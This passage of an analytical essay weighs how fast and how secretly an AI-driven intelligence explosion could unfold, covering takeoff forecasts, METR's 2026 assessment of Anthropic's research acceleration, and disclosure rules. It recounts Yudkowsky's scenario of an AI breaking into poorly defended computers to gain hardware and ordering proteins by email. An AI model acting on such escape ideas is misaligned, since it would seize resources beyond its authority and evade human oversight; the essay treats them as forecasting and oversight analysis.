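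Data is a harder limit to assess. Language models learned most of what they know from internet text, and the supply of new text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. People will also struggle to write examples for a model that is better than they are. Models can instead learn from quick, checkable results, as they already do in mathematics and coding, and much AI research provides such results. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in a field like biology might depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world, so a model could become superhuman at improving AI without becoming superhuman at much else.

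Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, describes another limit, which would apply even to a company with plenty of researchers and chips. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because the company already has the idea. Extra researchers therefore help only if the company can divide up the research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is software that lets a team of AI agents coordinate on one project.

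Parallelization technology sets a maximum on the number of researchers a company can use at any one time. The effect of automation then depends on how quickly that maximum rises:

| How quickly parallelization technology improves | What happens after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as quickly as the research workforce grows | An explosion, as in the standard equation |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than the technology the research is advancing | A slower explosion |
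| Only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster progress, but no lasting acceleration |

Trammell gives two reasons why the maximum is finite in AI research. First, some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each experiment. Second, researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model should coordinate in this way much more easily than people, so Trammell expects a large one-time boost. But identical copies share the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

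Yudkowsky counted speed as one of AI's great advantages, since chips carry out billions of steps per second and a neuron fires at most about 200 times. That advantage speeds up an AI's thinking but not its experiments. A researcher who plans an experiment in a second and then waits a day for the result isn't much faster overall than one who plans it in an hour.

### A kind of AI that needs few chips

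All of these limits assume that AI continues to be made roughly as it is now. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much their developers improve them. He thinks somebody will instead discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that needs very little compute.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the whole design has to fit in a fairly small genome. People invented farming, science and computers with this same design, although it had not evolved for any of them. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it. He guesses that a program built on it could learn to think at human level and speed on roughly one gaming graphics chip. This learning would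 take less than a thousandth of the compute that companies used to train language models in 2022.

He also expects the final stretch of research to be short. Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but helps them little beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting a program like this to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it far better than any human took very little additional research. He estimates that a brain-like AI would need between zero and 30 person-years of work to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. He expects this to take no more than two years, and possibly less than a week if a single training run is enough.

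This would again involve a small team and a sudden jump, as in the scenarios of the 2000s, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky expected the jump because the AI would improve itself. In Byrnes's account, improving the AI is easy once people understand the algorithm, so the jump comes even if people do all the work. By the time the AI was good enough to do AI research, it would already be good at everything else, so self-improvement would shorten only the last part of the takeoff.

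Several of his arguments are reasonable. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible without a datacenter, and the compute needs of today's models are a poor guide to those of a very different algorithm. He has also answered the objection that language models needed a long series of algorithmic improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a follow-up from February 2026, he discusses estimates that algorithms become three or four times as efficient each year. He finds this picture somewhat misleading and attributes such gains largely to language models' heavy use of data and compute, which he thinks a brain-like AI would not share.

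His weakest claim is that almost no research separates an impressive brain-like AI from a superintelligent one. Language models also have a fairly simple core, yet companies have needed years of work to make them useful. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* also doubted the claim, noting that many older arguments for a gradual takeoff apply to any kind of AI. A rough version of a new algorithm would probably be useful for something before the finished version was superintelligent, and companies would then pour money and researchers into it.

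Events since 2025 have also counted against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to search engines or programming software, because they now carry out some research projects with little supervision. If a simple core of intelligence exists, AI researchers at a large company may be the ones to find it. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But it matters a good deal for the comparison with seed AI, because the company's loop could then end in the sudden jump of the older scenario.

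### What evidence would decide

AI companies could settle part of the argument by publishing how much compute they used for research and for training each year. Those figures would replace the fixed one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu's estimates depend on. Whitfill and Wu also hope to run randomized trials. A trial could give similar teams of researchers different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. If the teams with less compute did nearly as well, compute would seem much less likely to be a bottleneck.

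A company could also take many ideas that worked in small experiments and test them all at full scale. A high success rate would support Davidson, and a low one would support the frontier-experiments model. Only a few companies have enough chips for this, and they may already know the answer from their own work.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination software raises it. The experiment is cheap enough for outside researchers to run.

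Evidence about Byrnes's view would be harder to get in time. He expects that no language model will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, so a model that did would be strong evidence against his view. A program that learned language and reasoning from scratch on a handful of chips would support it, but by his own estimate superintelligence would then be at most two years away.

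## How long a takeoff would take

Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to last weeks or hours. Most people who expect one today think it would take months or years, mainly because today's AI has to wait for experiments and training runs that a seed AI was supposed to skip. Their forecasts differ widely, and nobody could compare them with a measurement until November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

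### Weeks or hours

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In that time the AI would become able to produce inventions that would take people decades.

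He was less definite at other times. In a 2013 paper that Forethought quotes, he allowed for "months or years, or days or seconds". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view as a process lasting a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

A takeoff lasting hours requires an AI that thinks at electronic speed. In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's enormous parallelism mostly makes up for its slow neurons. If so, a mid-sized group of computers running the right program could think much faster than a person. In his view, nobody knew how to write that program because theory was far less advanced than hardware, so getting the theory right would suddenly speed up high-grade thinking.

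A fast takeoff also needs an AI that can edit its own code, so that each improvement takes effect as soon as the AI finds it. Having more hardware immediately available helps too. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that calculates it will need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years of work would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. He thought a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

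Finally, the AI must not have to wait for the outside world. Yudkowsky thought people made poor use of the experimental data they already had, which suggests that a better mind could go further without new experiments. A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that the internet would give the AI only existing knowledge and that it would still have to test its ideas, as physicists do with the Large Hadron Collider.

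The same commenter's prediction describes the AI companies of 2026 well. The commenter expected a working AI's code to be small and already well optimized, and its mind to be a mass of learned numbers and connections that nobody, including the AI, could understand by reading them. Such an AI, the commenter wrote, could still build a better successor, but the "self" part of self-improvement might not work.

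Automated AI research shares only one of Yudkowsky's premises, that the AI thinks much faster than people. Agent-3 in *AI 2027* works thirty times as fast as a person, so it can do a month's thinking in a day. But it can't read its successor's weights and edit them directly, and a large training run can take three months however fast the researchers think. There is also little spare hardware to seize, because the companies already use most of the chips that suit large models. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* gives two reasons why a takeoff might last years or decades, both of which apply to today's models. The learning algorithm might demand too much of the hardware, or the AI might depend on feedback that arrives in real time.

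### Seventeen months

Chan and colleagues calculate how long a company would need to make progress ten times as fast once AI does all its research. They start from estimates that better software alone now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With the average returns from past data, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace reaches ten times today's after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine:

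4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling of software quality | Length in months | Months since full automation | Pace afterwards, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 times |
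| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes at the end. In the first year, the company completes nearly four doublings, compared with nearly three at today's pace. Over the full 17 months, it makes as much software progress as it would in a little over three years at today's pace, which is a lot but not yet an explosion. Progress after that would be much faster if the trend continued.

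The later rows are hard to reconcile with how companies train models. From the third doubling on, each one takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes two weeks. To keep this pace, the company would have to improve models it had already trained or make its training runs much shorter. The calculation also leaves out any limits that compute and data might place on progress.

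The result is sensitive to λ, which measures how much extra researchers help, even if r stays the same. The 17-month estimate assumes a λ of 1.40, which is suspiciously high. With a λ of 1, reaching ten times the pace would take about 23 months. With a λ of 0.5, it would take more than three and a half years, and software would have to become over ten million times better.

The estimate is too long because it assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now. This leaves out any immediate speedup from replacing the company's human researchers with a far larger and faster automated staff. If full automation immediately made progress eight times faster, the same nine doublings would take about two months.

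### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought includes this initial jump. It begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check that the new models are safe. Three parameters then drive the result:

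- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden think progress will probably (about 60%) go on accelerating after the jump, at least at first.
- Software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

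The simulation draws a value for each parameter at random and then doubles the software again and again. After each doubling it lowers r slightly, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Many runs with different values give these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

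The years in the table are years of overall progress, including the part that normally comes from new chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. Three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between that and OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden think progress could easily be more than three times faster over a year, but not thirty times faster without a radically new approach to AI.

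The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial jump in the speed of software progress. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. A company could therefore make three years of overall progress in one year without an r above 1.

The evidence for the jump consists mostly of guesses. Five researchers estimated that overall progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5, which implies 10 times for software. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. *AI 2027*'s background research asked researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, and used their answer of 40% to calculate a speed-up of 21 times. None of these people had worked with 900 times as much research labour, so it is unsurprising that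 their answers differ. Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in their specific numbers.

The quality of the researchers matters even more than their number. *AI 2027*'s background research estimated that an AI better than any human at coding would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 5, and that one better than any human at all of AI research would speed it up by a factor of 417. Davidson and Houlden say their starting point is closer to the coding AI, and they estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* group's median scenario.

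In the story, about nine months pass between fully automated coding and superintelligence. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. At that rate, the nine months would become ten to thirteen months. But the pace of the early part of the story is a poor guide to the pace of the later part, which depends on abilities that no model had yet.

These forecasts estimate how long changes inside a company would take. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At about 3% growth a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. The definition was useful in the debate with Yudkowsky because it addressed whether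 AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. It fits a software-only explosion less well, because a company could make its research ten times faster in 17 months while factories, laboratories and regulators took years to catch up, and the takeoff might still count as slow.

| Forecast | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI feeds its improvements back into itself | Far beyond human ability | Weeks or hours |
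| *AI 2027* | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | About 9 months |
| Forethought, 2025 | Fully automated research | Three years of progress made | A year or less (about 60% likely) |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Fully automated research | Progress ten times as fast | About 17 months |

### What METR measured

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute and staff numbers, though Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the published version (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have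 been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

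Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's internal models make that reading much harder to defend. METR's time horizons, however, have grown at a steady exponential rate since 2024 with no similar break, although they come from public models and different tasks.

If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

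The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also says the result is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and simple arithmetic supports this. In that scenario, algorithms and compute each supply half of progress, so overall progress doubles when algorithmic progress triples, which happens in January 2027. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores are not the same as algorithmic progress.

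### Anthropic's threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article by Nicholas Zinner, explains the threshold for this kind of acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. A company reaches the threshold when it makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because it could speed up progress much less. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling in the pace of progress, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting such a doubling.

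Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

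On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, a new model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner also notes that the filing names no models and gives no size or date for the expected acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the company, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

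Anthropic has a good reason to act on expectations. Its filing describes much of the evidence as "lagging indicators", because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished. In an earlier version, dated 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark trend.

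### The case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that using AI to improve AI will not cause a runaway takeoff. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up their current pace, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down. He also thinks that real research is much harder than benchmarks, so impressive figures for AI's abilities translate into much smaller gains in practice.

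Naam's estimate is more pessimistic than those of Cunningham and colleagues. Their figures imply that the loop needs to be about 1.7 to 4 times stronger, or that it may already be strong enough if Ho's newer estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Naam's conclusion could be right, but only if several uncertain quantities have unfavourable values.

Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR published its evidence of acceleration less than six weeks later. This weakens his case but does not refute it, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, while Naam's main claim is about whether the loop could sustain itself without ever more chips and staff. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might too. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic and doubts that the answer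 matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion.

### What one doubling can show

A doubled pace is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research a great deal, and we would expect to see it early in an explosion. But we would also see it early in the growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI automates the easier half of the work and then stalls. A company in that position would make two years of progress every year, but its pace would not keep increasing.

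The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR also tested the models' judgement by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. If choosing research directions requires the same kind of judgement, coding and optimization could keep getting faster while the models' poor judgement held back the research as a whole.

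The time between successive doublings of the pace would be more informative. In the growth equation, if r stays above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace doubles in about nine months, again in less than five, and a third time in a little over two. If AI had automated only the easier work, the second doubling would come late or not at all.

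METR's method would have trouble tracking such a curve. It used about a year of new models to estimate one doubling, and that estimate is still uncertain by almost a factor of two. The second and third doublings in the example together take seven months. If Anthropic's pace took a year to double and followed the equation from there, it would reach four times the old rate by about April 2027 and eight times by July. The real curve would probably lag behind because people still do much of the research. But if Anthropic's models were still improving at only twice the old rate at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence that the loop was not yet speeding itself up.

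## Whether a takeoff could stay hidden

A project can try to hide its existence, its models' abilities, or its methods. A small team in 2008 could have hidden all three, and in the scenarios of the 2000s, outsiders would probably have learned nothing until the takeoff was over. Today's AI companies can hide their methods fairly well and their models' abilities for a while, but everyone knows that they are trying to automate their research. Outsiders also know that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, because the company let METR study its internal data and publish a conclusion.

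### A basement without windows

In a 2011 debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the scenario he and his colleagues tended to imagine as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. A team much like the small AI teams of the time finds some deep new insights and combines them with published research. It then works in its basement for a while and creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

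In the seed AI scenario, the team doesn't need to hide its work. Many small groups were trying to build general AI and none had come close, so nobody had much reason to watch any one of them. If the takeoff then lasted only weeks or hours, it would be over before anyone had time to notice. The AI might not need to do anything conspicuous afterwards either. When an audience member objected that it would have to build mines and factories, Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to predict how proteins fold could email a DNA sequence to a laboratory service and get the proteins back in three days.

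Yudkowsky did expect the team to keep its ideas to itself. Another audience member said that researchers have economic and social reasons to release partial results and imperfect products, which should make progress more gradual. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private "and hope that everyone else releases their results". Asked whether the team would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world, he agreed and added that it wasn't planning to have any windows in the basement. The audience laughed both times, and he was partly joking, but his answer fits the closed-source project he had described in 2001. The institute intended to hide its methods, but nobody would see the takeoff coming mainly because the team would be small, its computers ordinary and the jump very fast.

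In November 2008, Hanson described UberTool, a hypothetical company that would hide its progress on a set of tools that were unusually good at improving one another. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a closed project cuts itself off from them. In 2011 he compared the basement team to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on an island with a few helpers. These objections are reasons to doubt that a hidden project could succeed, but they give no reason to think that anyone would find one that did.

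The debaters also took a question about governments keeping their AI research secret. Yudkowsky wasn't very afraid of this because governments had been so bad at basic AI research. Hanson thought secrecy made sense for a technology with a direct military use in a total war, but that in other circumstances governments often spoil a technology by hiding it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether a government would notice somebody else's project. He expected a state to nationalize any project on its territory that it thought was close to a takeoff, so it mattered a great deal whether the state would notice one in time. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking hard, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. Bostrom thought they could watch the few best-funded projects fairly easily, but finding every small one would be much harder because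 AI research needed only a personal computer. Most capable researchers leave a trail of papers, conference talks and forum posts, but a team that meant to stay hidden from the start could pose as an ordinary software project, and only skilled people who read its code would find out what it was doing.

Bostrom's argument depends on how much hardware the work needs. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could learn to think at human level on roughly one gaming chip, governments would have the same trouble finding a project that Bostrom described. Automated research on language models is much easier to find.

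### Public companies with private models

An AI company needs datacenters, thousands of staff and a lot of investors' money. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November stock-market listing. A company that wants investors to pay that much has to tell them what it is building, and Anthropic did warn them that AI was about to accelerate its research. But a company does not have to tell investors about each new model its researchers start using.

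In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology invited people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to a closed workshop on automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI* that researchers at the leading companies often begin using new models before the public can. One company employee described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Outsiders could not see this until he mentioned it.

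The participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues warn that enormous acceleration could happen "in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects" until the resulting systems start operating outside those companies, when their impact would suddenly be very large.

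During a takeoff, the public could fall further behind the most advanced models even if no company became more secretive than it is now. Suppose a company always uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. If progress becomes twice as fast, that delay hides six months' worth of progress at the old pace. If progress becomes ten times as fast, it hides two and a half years' worth.

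A company might also choose not to release its best models at all. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at a leading AI company. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In the detailed results, only ten of the 20 people who answered clearly expected companies to keep such models internal. Four expected public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the government. The two counts may differ because the lead author sorted the interview themes by hand, while Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the detailed results.

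Neither count is a good estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The reasons that participants gave are more useful than the numbers:

| Reasons to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors could use it to catch up | 12 | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
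| Serving customers uses chips that research needs | 10 | The government would step in | 7 |
| Others could misuse or copy it | 6 | The company's culture or business model favours openness | 6 |
| | | Customers in other fields would find valuable uses for it | 4 |
| | | The secret would get out anyway | 3 |

The argument about chips gets stronger as models improve. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. At that rate, a company would lose money by selling the compute to most customers. But a startup founder thought people overrated the chance that companies would keep their models secret, because the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and therefore have to show growing revenue.

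A company can get most of both benefits by selling a weaker model. One participant expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to train the cheaper models that customers get. OpenBrain does something similar in *AI 2027* when it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. This seems to me the most likely kind of secrecy, because it brings in money without giving competitors the best model. It would also be hard to detect. Two of the researchers said a company's decision to keep its models internal would be an important milestone. Outsiders would notice if a company stopped releasing anything, but they might not notice a growing gap between its internal models and its products if the products kept improving steadily.

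The participants generally used "internal" to mean that a company would withhold a model from customers, but not necessarily from the government. A takeoff could therefore be hidden from the public while a few officials knew about it. One researcher at a leading company thought the government would not tolerate being left out and that "the FBI would raid them".

### What METR could see and publish

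Companies' own reports give outsiders some information, but often not in a form they can check. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* said outsiders had "very limited visibility" into how much AI was speeding up development. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, relied on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this evidence was not public, although METR had seen some of it through other work with the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

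Over the year, companies gave METR more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used for their own work. Three later reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of access can vary:

| Published | Subject | What METR had | What Anthropic could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | It could edit the summary |
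| 20 October | Risks from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report | It could redact any part or veto publication |
| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of work at the company, about fifteen interviews, and internal data | It could redact non-public information |

Anthropic edited the September summary by METR (2026), and METR approved the final text before it appeared. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes. They also expected better terms in future. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could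 help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and as much evidence as they can.

The November assessment was the first big test of this approach. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

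These redactions matter more because the evidence was unclear. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the questions where other experts would be most likely to disagree.

METR's trustworthiness is also open to dispute. Salvaggio describes it as an independent organization "with close ties to the industry it monitors" and notes that its report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. The more serious problem is that METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work. METR did contradict Anthropic's public account by finding it plausible that the company had already crossed its own safety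 threshold. That deserves only limited credit, because investors may well like to hear that a company's research is speeding up.

METR's access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was also just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement left out the possibility that mattered most, a speedup above 2, and outsiders learned of it only in November.

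Anthropic redacted part of METR's assessment, but outsiders could still learn from the published version roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, though not how it did so. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had only that version to go on when judging that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

A company's methods are often the best evidence for why it is moving so fast. When Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. It said its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, but that this was also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. To tell whether a jump came from a human idea or from the start of an intelligence explosion, an outsider may need details that the company has good commercial reasons to protect.

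Even the company lacks some of the information that outsiders are missing. Anthropic noticed its own acceleration only afterwards. As early as March, Transformer quoted Anthropic as saying that it "is becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its models had crossed its thresholds for AI research. Toner and colleagues add that even good new data might not settle whether an explosion was coming, because experts make different assumptions about how AI research works. Complete openness would therefore not guarantee an early warning, though it would let more people look for one.

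### What companies must report

According to Toner and colleagues, the public's information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. They noted in January 2026 that recent transparency laws for leading AI developers did not focus on signs that AI was taking over the research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is one of the few laws that mention internal use. A developer must publish a report when it makes a new leading model available to others, but not when only its own staff use the model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a public-records request. Because the summaries concern catastrophic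 risk, a company whose research had become several times faster might not have to report the speedup if it judged the risk to be low. If research were ten times faster, a great deal could also happen between summaries.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear. Its obligations for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The preamble says they should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says the relevant obligations should always apply to the most powerful models, those that pose a "systemic risk". A company that kept such a model for its own research could cite the first statement in its defense, and a regulator could cite the second in response.

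Without stronger rules, companies decide what to publish. Some have published quite a lot, including Anthropic's measure of how much research its models complete autonomously and OpenAI's figures on how much research compute its coding models use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR. In his view, these fall short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

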